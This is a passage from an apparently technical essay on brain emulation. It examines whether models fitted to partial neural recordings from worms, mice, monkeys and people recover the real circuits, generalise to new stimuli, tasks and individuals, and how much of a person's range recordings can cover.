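With unlimited data, the best-fitting value is a = Cov(z₁, z₂) / Var(z₁), where z₁ is the recorded neuron's activity and z₂ is the hidden neuron's. If both neurons receive equal, independent noise, a is 1/3. With two hidden neurons in the chain, it is 7/15, or about 0.47. As the chain grows, it approaches 1, the value at which activity would never fade. The recorded neuron in the fitted model therefore has a memory that comes from the hidden neurons in the real system.

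Qian and colleagues found similar errors with several other fitting methods, and even when they gave the model extra units to represent the unrecorded neurons. But when the circuit really was a line attractor, the model correctly identified it from 5% of the neurons. Newer methods may do better. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025) describes one that also adds units for unrecorded neurons. Its developers tested it on simulated rings and on cells that track the direction of a mouse's head.

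Such an error could go unnoticed in an emulation for a long time. If an animal remembers with a chain and its copy with a line attractor, the two will behave alike after short pauses. After a pause longer than the chain lasts, the animal will have forgotten, but the copy may still remember.

Knowing some of the wiring can prevent this kind of mistake. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a simulated zebrafish in which one group of neurons depended on input from another. A model that was free to use any connections missed most of this input and instead generated the activity inside the receiving group. A second model was given a list of the connections between the groups, but not their strengths. It recovered the strengths and whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. After a large disturbance, it also settled much as the simulated fish did, while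 the first model oscillated.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked how many neurons researchers must record if they already have the connectome. They trained a "student" network to match part of a "teacher" network's activity. The student had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how readily each one responds. Two of the teachers used real wiring, one from the circuits that control movement in fly larvae and the other from those that track head direction in adult flies.

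The preprint *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that a network's wiring alone often did not determine its activity. But when a "student" network with the same wiring was also trained on recordings from a few neurons, it predicted the unrecorded ones well above chance. The number of recorded neurons it needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the network's size. A student without the wiring could not predict the unrecorded neurons.

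The last result is some evidence against the low-fidelity route, but Beiran and Litwin-Kumar did not test behaviour, and an emulation that gets the behaviour right doesn't have to predict every neuron correctly.

### What happened in the worm

The worm *C. elegans* allows a test on a real nervous system. Researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, so if wiring were enough to predict activity, they should have been able to do so in this worm first.

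In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to stimulate neurons in the worm's head, one every 30 seconds, while recording the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical standard, stimulating the first neuron affected the second in 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%. The signal could travel directly or through other cells.

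The team compared these responses with a simulation based on the wiring. Pairs for which the simulation predicted a strong response tended to respond more strongly. But its predictions of response size had an R² below zero, which is worse than predicting the average response for every pair. Agreement was still poor after the team adjusted the strength and sign of each connection to fit the measurements. Many pairs joined by a synapse showed no response, while some pairs with no direct connection responded strongly.

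Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals outside synapses, as in Byrnes's oxytocin example. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many cells responded when Randi and colleagues stimulated it. In mutant worms that cannot release these chemicals properly, three of the responding cell types reacted weakly or not at all. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate entirely this way.

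These results count against the idea that a worm's brain activity can be calculated from its wiring, but they don't support relying on passive recording either, because the team learned which neurons affect which by stimulating them. Passive recording would have revealed correlations between whichever neurons happened to be active, without showing which drove which. The stimulation data also predicted the correlations between neurons in unstimulated worms better than the wiring did.

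The measurements also have limits. The worms were immobilised, and the genetic changes that made their neurons respond to light also made them sluggish. On a plate they crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The same stimulation could produce a response in one trial and none in the next.

The wiring looked much more useful in a later model from the same laboratory. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* again used recordings of worms under stimulation, but fitted a model that could have a connection only where the worm has a synapse. On worms left out of the fitting, the model's predictions were 92% as good as the reproducibility of the responses allowed. Shuffling the wiring made the predictions much worse, and adding connections that the worm lacks did not improve them.

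The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that a version of the model without the wiring constraint also performed poorly. This may be the most important comparison for the low-fidelity route, because that version had stimulation data and still did badly without a connectome. However, it was a simple linear model with data from a limited number of animals. A larger network with far more data might not need the connectome.

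The wired model's success suggests that chemical signals outside synapses account for a fairly small part of the responses. Matthew Creamer, one of its developers, told The Transmitter that these signals may still be very important for particular pairs of neurons. Differences between animals could also make them look less important than they are.

Even a good wiring map does not show directly where signals go. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compares the worm's wiring with the network of measured responses. Only one pair of neurons, AVEL and AVER, was among the best-connected cells in both. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a smaller circuit, the neurons that control forward and backward crawling. It simulates stimulating them one at a time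 and compares the results with Randi's measurements.

### Fewer dimensions than neurons

Supporters of the low-fidelity route can reply that they do not need to record most neurons, because neurons do not vary independently. The *dimensionality* of brain activity is the number of separate patterns needed to describe it. Suppose the activity of 300 neurons is always some mixture of 30 patterns. If researchers know how much each pattern contributes to each neuron, they can record 30 suitable neurons, solve for the strengths of the 30 patterns, and calculate the activity of the other 270 neurons.

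With noise, they need more than 30, and in practice they also have to learn the patterns from the data. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that an extremely small sample can give a badly wrong reconstruction even when researchers already know the equations the patterns follow. The remedy is to record more neurons.

The required sample size therefore depends on the dimensionality, which Mineault and colleagues estimate at about 30 for the worm and 10,000 to a million for the mouse. These estimates may rise with longer or cleaner recordings.

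The mouse range is so wide partly because the largest recordings cover only about 1% of the brain, and nobody knows how the number of dimensions grows as more neurons are recorded. Suppose a recording of this size contained 10,000 dimensions. The whole brain would also have 10,000 if the number had already levelled off, 100,000 if it grew with the square root of the number of neurons, and a million if it grew in direct proportion. Worms and zebrafish require much less extrapolation because existing recordings cover far more of their brains.

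A record-breaking recording of a million neurons might be plenty at the low end of the mouse range, 10,000 dimensions, because it would contain a hundred neurons for each dimension. It would hardly be enough at the high end, a million dimensions.

### What Takens' theorem promises

In 1981 the Dutch mathematician Floris Takens proved a theorem that seems to solve the sampling problem. It implies that repeated measurements of a single quantity can reveal the complete state of a system with many variables. For example, one photograph of a swinging pendulum shows only its position, but two taken a moment apart also show which way it is moving. In a more complicated system, each part's behaviour reflects the earlier states of the parts that affect it, so a long enough series of readings from one part can replace readings from all of them.

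If the system's state has m dimensions, 2m + 1 evenly spaced readings are enough to tell any two states apart. For a worm whose state has 30 dimensions, 61 readings are enough. For a mouse whose state has 10,000, the number is 20,001, or almost seven minutes of recording in 20-millisecond steps.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions:

- The system must be deterministic, so that the same state always leads to the same next state.
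- Nothing outside may influence it. Later versions of the theorem allow some outside inputs, but the modeller generally has to know what they are.
- Its states must change smoothly and stay within limits.
- The measured quantity must reflect the whole system. A neuron that receives no signals from some region, even indirectly, reveals nothing about it.
- The readings must contain no noise.

Brains and brain recordings break several of these conditions. The senses constantly bring in new input, and synapses sometimes fail to pass on a signal, apparently at random. Noise is probably the worst problem, because a distant neuron's effect on one cell's activity may be far too small to detect. The theorem helps explain why it is worth giving a model a recording's recent history, but it does not guarantee that one small patch of cortex reveals the rest of the brain.

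Knowing a system's state also doesn't explain how the system works, as the example of neurons A, B and C showed. Qian and colleagues applied methods based on Takens' idea to their two memory circuits, and the methods did not appear to distinguish the chain from the line attractor. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) examines the same problem in a single neuron, simulated with the standard equations for how electrical currents make a cell fire. The researchers trained models on the current entering the cell and the cell's voltage. Recovering the cell's hidden states was not enough to show that a model had recovered the rules by which those states change.

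### Stanford's super-resolution hypothesis

The Stanford Digital Brain Project hopes to model brain activity more finely than its instruments can measure it, which requires a more ambitious kind of inference from partial data. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute proposes that a model that must also match detailed behaviour will rival the resolution of implanted electrodes, and calls this the super-resolution modelling hypothesis.

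Two blurry measurements can together give a precise answer. Suppose a scanner measures the total activity of two neighbouring patches of cortex and gets 10. The patches could be at 5 and 5, or at 9 and 1. A second instrument counts the first patch's activity twice and the second's once, and gets 14. The only values that fit both measurements are 4 for the first patch and 6 for the second.

With a third patch, many answers would fit again, and every cubic millimetre of cortex contains thousands of neurons. Measurements at successive moments add equations, but they also add unknowns unless the model specifies how activity changes over time. Most of the fine detail would therefore have to come from the model's learned or built-in assumptions about plausible brain activity. Those assumptions might be good enough if Yamins is right that there are few ways to do what the brain does. Otherwise,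 the model could fill in details that look realistic but are wrong.

Researchers could test this with people who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, such as locating where their seizures start. The patients would do some of the project's tasks, and the model would have to predict the electrode signals from their scans and behaviour, without training on any electrode data from those patients. It should beat a simple interpolation of the scans and come close to the noise ceiling. Its predictions for each patient should also match that patient's signals better than another patient's. Otherwise, it may have learned only what is typical. The outside data the project plans to use for testing could include such recordings. Researchers could do the test more thoroughly in monkeys because they could place many more electrodes.

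### What stimulation could settle

A model could pass that test and still be wrong about what causes what. A stricter test would be whether it can predict the effects of stimulating the brain. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues fitted networks to recordings from mice, then tested whether the networks could predict the effects of switching neurons on or off with light, which were not in the fitting data. The generic networks that most researchers use did poorly. Some versions with more realistic features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, did better. General biological knowledge can therefore partly substitute for a wiring map.

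Modellers can also include stimulation in the training data. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this determines the hidden variables up to an *affine* transformation, meaning that the model may stretch, rotate or shift them together. Such changes are like switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius and need not affect the model's predictions. Among the conditions are that the data include periods without stimulation and that the noise has a suitable form. The researchers applied their method to people with implanted electrodes. They had to leave out the channels at the stimulated sites, where the pulses drown out the signal, but proved that the guarantee can still hold without those channels.

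The review *Connectomes* distinguishes the connectome, which shows which neurons can affect each other, from the "effectome", which would show how strongly they do. Only experiments that disturb the brain can recover the effectome, but the connectome makes this easier by ruling out most possible connections.

Worms would be a good test of how much passive recordings can achieve alone. Researchers could fit one model to passive recordings, a second to the same recordings plus the wiring map, and a third to the recordings plus some stimulation experiments. They could then compare how well all three predict the effects of stimulations not used in the fitting, including stimulations of two neurons at once. If the first model did as well as the others, the worry about identifiability would matter much less in practice. If it failed even with far more data, the low-fidelity route would need either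 stimulation or a wiring map.

Such experiments take much longer in larger brains. At one neuron every 30 seconds, stimulating each of the 188 neurons in a worm's head once takes about an hour and a half. Stimulating every pair would take six days, and stimulating each of a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons would take more than 60 years. If brain activity has far fewer dimensions than neurons, researchers could save time by stimulating whole patterns instead of individual neurons.

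In people, researchers can perturb the brain only with a few electrodes implanted in patients or with magnetic pulses from outside the head, which affect huge numbers of neurons at once. The suppressive input that Das and Fiete proposed also did not target single cells, so magnetic pulses might still be informative. But their simulations relied on recordings of individual neurons, which a scanner cannot provide.

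## Do the models predict well under conditions they were not trained on?

Researchers can rarely stimulate a person's brain, but they can easily change what the person is watching or doing and check whether a model still predicts the recordings. This test measures how well the model predicts under distribution shift, whatever its inner workings, but it doesn't show which neurons drive which others.

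Suppose a model has learned to predict Anna's brain activity while she watches cookery programmes. The stimulus changes if she watches a silent western instead. The task changes if she watches another cookery programme but has to decide which cook to hire. The person changes if her brother Ben watches in her place. A change of mood or bodily state, such as fear or hunger, is like a change of task, because the same programme then affects the same brain differently.

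A copy of Anna would meet new stimuli, tasks and moods every day. Transfer to new people matters mainly because a model that already predicts most of Ben's activity needs fewer recordings of him.

### How researchers score the predictions

For each neuron or brain region, researchers calculate the correlation r between the predicted and the recorded activity in a held-out test. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. Many teams then divide it by the noise ceiling:

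r_norm = r / r_max

For example, if the ceiling r_max is 0.89, a model with a raw correlation of 0.58 has a normalised correlation of 0.65. Squaring this shows that the model explains only 42% of the repeatable variation.

A good average can hide serious failures. A model that scores 0.7 on nine kinds of scene and 0 on the tenth averages 0.63, even though the tenth may be the one that includes a predator. Teams also average over neurons or regions, so accurate predictions for the hearing areas can make up for poor ones in the frontal areas involved in decisions. Correlation also ignores the size of responses, so a model that gets the timing exactly right but predicts every response at twice its real strength still scores 1. That might not matter for studying which neurons prefer which pictures, but a virtual mouse with doubled responses could behave very oddly.

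### Mice and new kinds of video

The best evidence that these models can transfer to new conditions comes from the visual cortex of mice. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network on eight mice's responses to natural videos, using more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons. The mice were awake and could run on a treadmill with their heads fixed in place.

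The network has four parts. One uses film of the mouse's eye to work out what image reaches the retina. Another summarises running speed and pupil size, which change with the animal's alertness. Both feed a core, which contains most of the model's capacity and is the same for every mouse. The last part, the readout, turns the core's output into a prediction for each recorded neuron:

ŷₙ(t) = exp( wₙ · hₙ(t) + bₙ )

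- ŷₙ(t) is the predicted activity of neuron n at time t.
- hₙ(t) is a list of 512 features that the core has computed for the spot in the picture to which neuron n responds.
- wₙ is a list of 512 weights, one for each feature, and bₙ sets the neuron's baseline.

With the two coordinates of its spot, each neuron needs only 515 numbers of its own.

To test the core, Wang and colleagues froze it and fitted the other three parts to four new mice, using only natural videos. They then tested the models on new natural videos and on five kinds of stimulus they had not used to train any part of the models: still photographs, drifting striped patches called Gabor filters, flashing dots, moving noise patterns, and fields of dots that drift together.

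On natural videos, models with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse for the median neuron's normalised correlation to pass 0.65. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. On the striped patches, the models with the shared core passed 0.55 with 16 minutes of data, and the others needed more than an hour. A normalised correlation of 0.55 means that the model explains about 30% of the repeatable variation (0.55 squared). The shared core also helped with the other four new kinds of stimulus.

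The team then used the models to run a classic experiment that finds the edge angle or direction of movement each neuron prefers. For the 11% of neurons with the sharpest preferences, the median difference between the angle the model predicted and the real neuron's preferred angle was 4 degrees. It was 7 degrees with a looser threshold that included 43% of the neurons. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, a later study, relied on this ability to predict responses under new conditions when it used the model to find what individual neurons respond to.

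The model was fitted to neural activity and never received anatomical data, but its readout weights still contain some information about anatomy. A simple classifier given only these weights identified which of 11 cell types a neuron belonged to with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% for guessing. Predicting cell type at this accuracy is still far from recovering the circuit.

These are strong results for new stimuli and new mice, but they provide much less evidence about how well the model predicts when the animal's state changes. Removing the part of the network that tracks running and pupil size lowered its accuracy by only 2.8%. Either alertness had little effect on the neurons in these sessions, or running and pupil size are poor measures of it. The model might predict less well for a hungry or frightened mouse. Wang and colleagues note that it covers only parts of the visual system under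 passive viewing.

### More data or bigger models

Some of the same researchers later tested how much this approach improves with scale. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice over 323 sessions, which they count as 150 billion tokens, one for each neuron at each time step. This way of counting gives far more tokens per second than Mineault's 280, because an average session covered about 7,000 neurons.

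OmniMouse can predict a neuron's activity from the video, the neuron's own past activity or the activity of other neurons. It can also infer the mouse's gaze, pupil size and running speed from neural activity. The scores below are raw single-trial correlations, not corrected for noise, so they look much lower than those of Wang and colleagues and can't be compared with them.

| Model size and training data | Next second of neural activity | The same, with the video | Gaze, pupil size and running |
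|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million weights, 8 sessions | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 5 million weights, 323 sessions | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 80 million weights, 323 sessions | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 300 million weights, 323 sessions | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

More data helped every time, but making the model larger than 80 million weights barely helped. Willeke and colleagues conclude that brain models are limited by a lack of data, whereas language models have so much text that engineers could improve them mainly by making them bigger. The researchers hope that richer recordings will eventually bring sudden new abilities. So far the improvement has been gradual, and using forty times as many sessions raised the small model's forecasting score only from 0.18 to 0.22.

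Willeke and colleagues also measured the improvement under familiar conditions, using held-out recordings from seven mice that were in every one of the nested training sets. They suspect that the videos were not varied enough. If so, another thousand hours of similar videos might do little to improve predictions for unfamiliar ones. The behaviour in their data was spontaneous running and eye movement, and they say it is unclear whether the approach would work for anything more complex.

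### Monkeys and altered photographs

In monkeys, much smaller changes caused large failures. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, recorded from 640 electrodes in seven macaques, mostly in the inferior temporal cortex. Over 109 sessions, the monkeys saw 8,233 different photographs for 83 milliseconds at a time. The encoding models, which were of a common type, used a linear formula to predict each electrode's response from the features of one of eight ready-made image networks.

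Madan and colleagues held out a random quarter of the photographs for the usual test. For the harder test, they held out the quarter with the highest value of one property, such as contrast or colour saturation, and trained the models on the rest. These held-out photographs still showed ordinary objects, people and animals.

Madan and colleagues scored the models by the squared normalised correlation. At best, a model kept 66% of its usual score, on photographs with a high colour temperature, and at worst only 20%, on highly saturated photographs. All eight networks lost accuracy on all five properties, and they also did so when the team held out the photographs with the lowest values instead. The ranking of the networks changed drastically from one shift to another, so the network that predicts best under familiar conditions may be a poor choice for unfamiliar ones.

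The linear formula probably explains part of the drop. If strongly saturated colours are rare in training, the data hardly constrain the weights on the features that respond to them. Some of the drop may also be statistical, because photographs that share a property may produce more similar responses, and a correlation falls when responses vary less, even if the errors are no larger.

It is hard to say why the mouse model transferred better, because the two teams used different species, brain areas and scores. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues trained their core on brain recordings. Another is that natural videos contain edges and movement at every angle, so drifting stripes may be less different from those videos than they look.

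### People and unfamiliar films

*The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public test in humans, a competition to predict the brain activity of four people watching films. For each person, entrants received 65 hours of fMRI recordings and the matching footage, which came from six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and four feature-length films. They could test their models on the seventh season as often as they liked. The organisers then gave them two hours of unfamiliar films without the recordings, and ranked the entries only on how well they predicted those recordings.

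The score was the raw correlation, averaged over 1,000 brain regions, the films and the four people. The organisers' simple linear model scored 0.20 on the new season of *Friends* and 0.09 on the unfamiliar films.

*TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's winning entry to the competition, which runs each film's dialogue, soundtrack and pictures through three existing networks. A further network combines their features over time, and a final layer, different for each person, predicts activity in the brain regions. During training, the team randomly hid one or two of the inputs so that the model would learn to work without them. For the competition, they combined the predictions of 1,000 versions of the model.

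TRIBE scored 0.32 on the new season and 0.21 on the unfamiliar films. Of those films, it did best on *Pulp Fiction*, at 0.26, and worst on a silent Charlie Chaplin film, at 0.17. It scored only 0.19 on the wildlife series *Planet Earth*, although its training films had included another BBC nature documentary.

None of these scores accounts for the noise ceiling, so part of the fall may not be due to the model. A silent film, for example, gives the hearing areas little to respond to. D'Ascoli and colleagues did estimate a ceiling for two films from the training set that each person had watched twice, and reported an average normalised correlation of 0.54. They describe this as 54% of the explainable variance, but a correlation has to be squared to give the share of variance explained, which is about 30% here.

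The design of the network made little difference. Two members of the fourth-place team point out in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (Scotti and Tripathy, 2025) that their entry was entirely linear, yet scored 0.209 to TRIBE's 0.215. They think the way each team combined its many models decided the winner. All the leading teams used ready-made networks to extract features from the films, and those features probably accounted for most of what their models could predict.

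The two teams also disagree about whether TRIBE's accuracy was levelling off as the hours of scanning increased. D'Ascoli and colleagues saw no plateau, while Scotti and Tripathy thought the same results showed the curve flattening. Both may be right. D'Ascoli's team later found that its next model improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of hours. On such a curve, accuracy keeps rising but each extra hour adds less, so going from 40 to 80 hours helps only as much as going from 20 to 40 did.

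### People and artificial images

Films still resemble one another in many ways. The Natural Scenes Dataset is a popular collection of fMRI recordings from eight people who looked at more than 70,000 photographs. Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) added a companion dataset, described in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, by scanning the same eight people while they looked at 284 much stranger images, including coloured noise, spirals, single words and scenes with altered contrast.

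Encoding models trained on the photographs predicted responses to the new, artificial images less well, in both the early and the later visual areas. Noise doesn't explain the difference, because the team corrected for it and the brain's responses to the artificial images were at least as repeatable as its responses to the photographs. The drop varied widely, and for some kinds of image the models did about as well as on photographs.

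The models also differed more on the new artificial images than on photographs. On photographs, the older image network AlexNet predicted early visual areas better and a newer one, a vision transformer, predicted later areas better, with gaps of at most 10 percentage points of explained variance. On the artificial images, the vision transformer did better in both early and later areas, by up to 25 points.

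In a control experiment, Gifford and colleagues trained models on photographs from some scanning sessions and tested them on photographs from others. The familiar score fell by 6.5 percentage points, while the unfamiliar score hardly changed. Part of a model's score on an ordinary held-out test may therefore come from patterns specific to one scanning session rather than from how the brain responds to images.

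The table shows scores under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The last column compares the variance explained in each, which makes the squared and unsquared scores roughly comparable.

| Test | Score | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Share of explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse model, Wang and colleagues | Normalised correlation, median neuron | Above 0.65 on natural videos, with under 30 minutes of data | Above 0.55 on drifting stripes, with 16 minutes of data | Unclear, because the amounts of data differ |
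| Monkey models, Madan and colleagues | Squared normalised correlation, relative to the familiar score | 1 | 0.20 to 0.66 | 20–66% |
| Algonauts baseline, Gifford and colleagues | Raw correlation | 0.20 | 0.09 | 20% |
| TRIBE, d'Ascoli and colleagues | Raw correlation | 0.32 | 0.21 | 45% |

The models almost always keep some of their accuracy under new conditions, so they have done more than memorise their training examples. But in the monkey and film tests they explained between a third and four-fifths less variance than usual, even though the subjects were still only looking and listening.

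In both monkeys and people, predictions tended to be worse the further the new images were from the training images, but this relationship is too weak to tell users reliably when to distrust a model. In monkeys, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.45, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks. In people it was −0.36, and that distance was based on the brain's responses to the new images, so users could calculate it only after scanning someone.

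### New people

In mice, a shared core can cut the data needed for a new animal by half or more. Meta has tried something similar in people on a much larger scale. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, the successor to the competition model. Of the 720 people recorded, 25 supplied the main training data, about 450 hours of scans. The team kept the other 695 to test the model on new people.

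During training, the team sometimes replaced the layer specific to one person with a general one, to prepare the model for people it has no recordings of. They then compared the model's predictions with the average response of everyone who had watched the same film or heard the same story. On the cleanest data set, the correlation was nearly 0.4, about twice the median participant's correlation with the group.

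TRIBE v2 can predict a group's average brain response better than most of its members' individual scans do. A single person's scan contains noise and personal quirks, which largely disappear from the group average and which the model doesn't reproduce. The comparison therefore tests only how well TRIBE v2 models the typical viewer.

The team fine-tuned TRIBE v2 to individuals, using up to an hour of each person's recordings, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy improved in every data set and was two to four times that of a linear model trained from scratch on the same person. This is an encouraging sign that a model of the typical mind can be adapted to an individual with little data.

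However, the extra hour came from the same study as the test, with the same scanner and similar material, so the model may have adapted to the study as well as to the person. A wrong-person control, like the one Asano and colleagues used for choices, would separate these effects. If Ben's model predicted Anna nearly as well as her own did, it would have learned little about Ben.

D'Ascoli and colleagues also found that slow drift in scanner signals can inflate such models' scores. A model that sees 100 seconds at a time can use the drift to score higher in regions that it otherwise predicts badly. The team removed the drift from the recordings, which lowered the scores significantly but made them more meaningful.

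### New tasks and states of mind

D'Ascoli and colleagues say that TRIBE v2 can also handle new tasks. They used it to simulate classic laboratory experiments in which volunteers look at briefly flashed pictures or take in isolated sentences. The model correctly identified the regions that respond most to faces, places, bodies and written characters, as well as two regions that respond differently to sentences about emotional pain and sentences about physical pain.

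These are real successes on material quite unlike a film, but each simulated experiment changed only what the person sees or hears. TRIBE v2 receives only the pictures, the sound, the words and sometimes a label for the person. If Anna watches the same cookery clip twice, once for pleasure and once to choose a cook, the model receives identical inputs and has to predict the same brain activity both times. Similarly, giving the model a sentence about somebody's grief tests a new stimulus but doesn't simulate a grieving listener. D'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the brain as a "passive observer" and doesn't yet produce behaviour.

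The recordings of responses to artificial images come closest to a test of a new task. In some runs, participants watched for changes in the brightness of a central dot, and in others they judged whether each image was the same as the last. Gifford and colleagues combined the responses from both tasks because they were interested in the images. The data are public, so other researchers could separate the tasks and check whether a model can predict how the responses differ between them.

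In the original photograph sessions, the same people had a different task, recognising pictures they had seen before. Each image also stayed on the screen for three seconds instead of two. Some of the lower accuracy on artificial images might therefore come from the change in task or timing.

Another data set, *NSD-Imagery*, contains scans of people who were imagining pictures instead of looking at them. Imagining is a different mental state from looking, but the data set is meant to test models that work backwards, from brain activity to pictures.

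*A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) compared the predictions of TRIBE, an encoding model, with which parts of YouTube videos people replay. It reduced the model's predicted response across the cortex to a single number for each second of a video, and this number failed to predict which parts people replayed. The number is a crude measure, and viewers may replay a passage because they missed a word, so the result doesn't rule out that the full pattern of predicted activity would do better. It is still a reason not to assume that a model that predicts brain activity well will also predict behaviour well.

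None of these studies tests whether a model trained on brain recordings can predict a person's brain activity during a kind of decision or emotional state absent from its training data. Centaur was tested on new tasks, but it was trained on behaviour alone. The organisers of the Algonauts challenge suggest attention, goal seeking and decision-making as subjects for a future competition, which could use recordings of people playing video games. The Stanford project's task recordings could also provide suitable data.

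### What would be convincing

A model could score highly on a new task without predicting how the task changes brain activity. Suppose people watch the same clips under two different instructions, and 90% of the repeatable variation in their brain activity under the second is the same as under the first. A model whose predictions don't depend on the instructions could then reach a normalised correlation of √0.9, or about 0.95, under the second.

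Researchers should therefore score the predicted change:

Δ(t) = y_B(t) − y_A(t)

Here y_A(t) and y_B(t) are a region's activity at the same moment of the same clip under instructions A and B. A model that ignores the instructions predicts no change and gets no credit.

The change in brain response between two instructions is hard to measure because the difference between two recordings contains the noise from both. If the repeatable variance under each instruction is 1, and a tenth of it is specific to that instruction, the change has a variance of 0.2. If a single trial has a noise variance of 1, the noise in the difference has a variance of 2. Participants would have to watch each clip ten times under each instruction to make the change as large as the noise. By then they would know the clips well, and their brains might respond differently as a result. Researchers could instead use more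 clips with fewer repeats and accept a lower noise ceiling.

A full test might involve 30 people, each doing 12 tasks in the scanner, including choices with real money at stake. Some sessions would take place after a bad night's sleep or under mild stress. Engineers would train a model on nine of the tasks, give it the instructions in words, and freeze it. The model would then predict the results of the other three tasks, which should differ in kind from the nine. If the nine included choosing between lotteries, for example, choosing between slot machines would be too easy a test.

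The model should predict people's choices and response times as well as their brain activity. The researchers should report results for each task and state separately, each with its own noise ceiling, because an average could hide a failure on one of them. They should compare the model with a linear model, with the average response of the other participants, and with a model that predicts people will respond as they did on the most similar training task. Each person's model should also predict that person better than the other 29 models do, to show that it has captured the individual.

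Researchers could do a smaller version in mice first. They could record the same neurons while a mouse watches the same videos on two days, once when it is thirsty and once after it has drunk its fill. They would train the model on other changes of state, such as hunger and tiredness, and give it as input the time since the mouse last had water. Correctly predicting how the responses to a picture of a water spout would change would be much better evidence for emulation than another tenth of a point in its score on natural videos.

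## How much of a person's range can recordings cover?

Anna's copy would keep meeting new conditions because no project can record everything she might do. Recordings can be incomplete in three separate ways. Coverage of neurons is the share of the brain's activity that the instruments pick up. Coverage of tasks is the share of a person's possible situations, activities and mental states that occur during recording. Coverage of time is the share of the person's life that the recordings span, which matters because people learn, forget and age.

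A project can do well on one of these and badly on the others. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings that 12 laboratories made with 699 probes in 139 mice. The probes picked up 621,733 units in 279 brain areas. Some units were clusters of several neurons, and 75,708 met a strict standard for single neurons. The areas make up 95% of the mouse brain's volume, according to the International Brain Laboratory's *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025).

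All the mice did the same task. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre and earn water. The pattern had one of five contrasts, the lowest of which made it invisible, and for dozens of trials at a time it appeared more often on one side. Two sides, five contrasts and two kinds of bias make 20 situations. A session had 645 trials on average, or about 30 per situation.

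A typical session recorded only some 200 of a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons, because most sessions used two probes and each probe yielded about 108 well-isolated neurons. The map is broad because it combines many mice, so it would suit a model of the typical mouse better than a copy of any one mouse. The task accounted for only about 5% of the variability in the neurons' activity, and the rest was ongoing activity. The recordings therefore contain much more than wheel-turning, but they can't show what the same neurons do when a mouse fights or cares for its young.

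### The arithmetic for one person

The Stanford project plans a much wider range of tasks. At ten seconds a trial, its 140 hours per person would make 50,400 trials.

Suppose ten features describe a situation, such as who else is present, how much is at stake and how tired the person is, and each feature has five possible values. That gives 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible situations. Even if no two trials were alike, a participant would encounter at most 0.5% of them. Going through them all once would take about 27,000 hours, or more than four and a half years of waking life.

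Rare events are easy to miss altogether. If something happens at random about once in 1,000 hours, or every two months of waking life, the chance that 140 hours contain no example is

P(none) = exp(−140/1000) ≈ 0.87

The full 14,000 hours would contain about 14 examples, probably from nearly as many people. That might be enough to model how people typically respond, but about 87 of the 100 participants would have no example. The calculation also assumes that the event is as common in the laboratory as elsewhere, which isn't true of car crashes or marriage proposals.

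### If behaviour is built from reusable parts

A low score for task coverage would matter less if people handle new situations by recombining skills they already have. Someone who can count money and speak French can count money in French without practising that combination. A model that had learned both skills could do the same.

How much recording this takes depends on how many features interact. If a response depends on combinations of at most k of the ten features, the number of separate effects to learn is

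N(k) = Σ C(10, j) × 4^j, for j = 0 to k

Here C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j features out of ten. The formula has a 4 instead of a 5 because one value of each feature serves as the baseline for the others.

| Most features that interact at once | Effects to learn | Trials per effect in 140 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | About 1,200 |
| 2 | 761 | 66 |
| 3 | 8,441 | 6 |
| 4 | 62,201 | 0.8 |
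| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.005 |

Six trials per effect would be few for noisy recordings, but perhaps enough, especially if a model trained on other people supplied a good starting point. If four features interact freely, there are more effects to estimate than trials. The low-fidelity route therefore works only if human behaviour belongs near the top of this table, where fewer features interact, and we can't tell from arithmetic whether it does.

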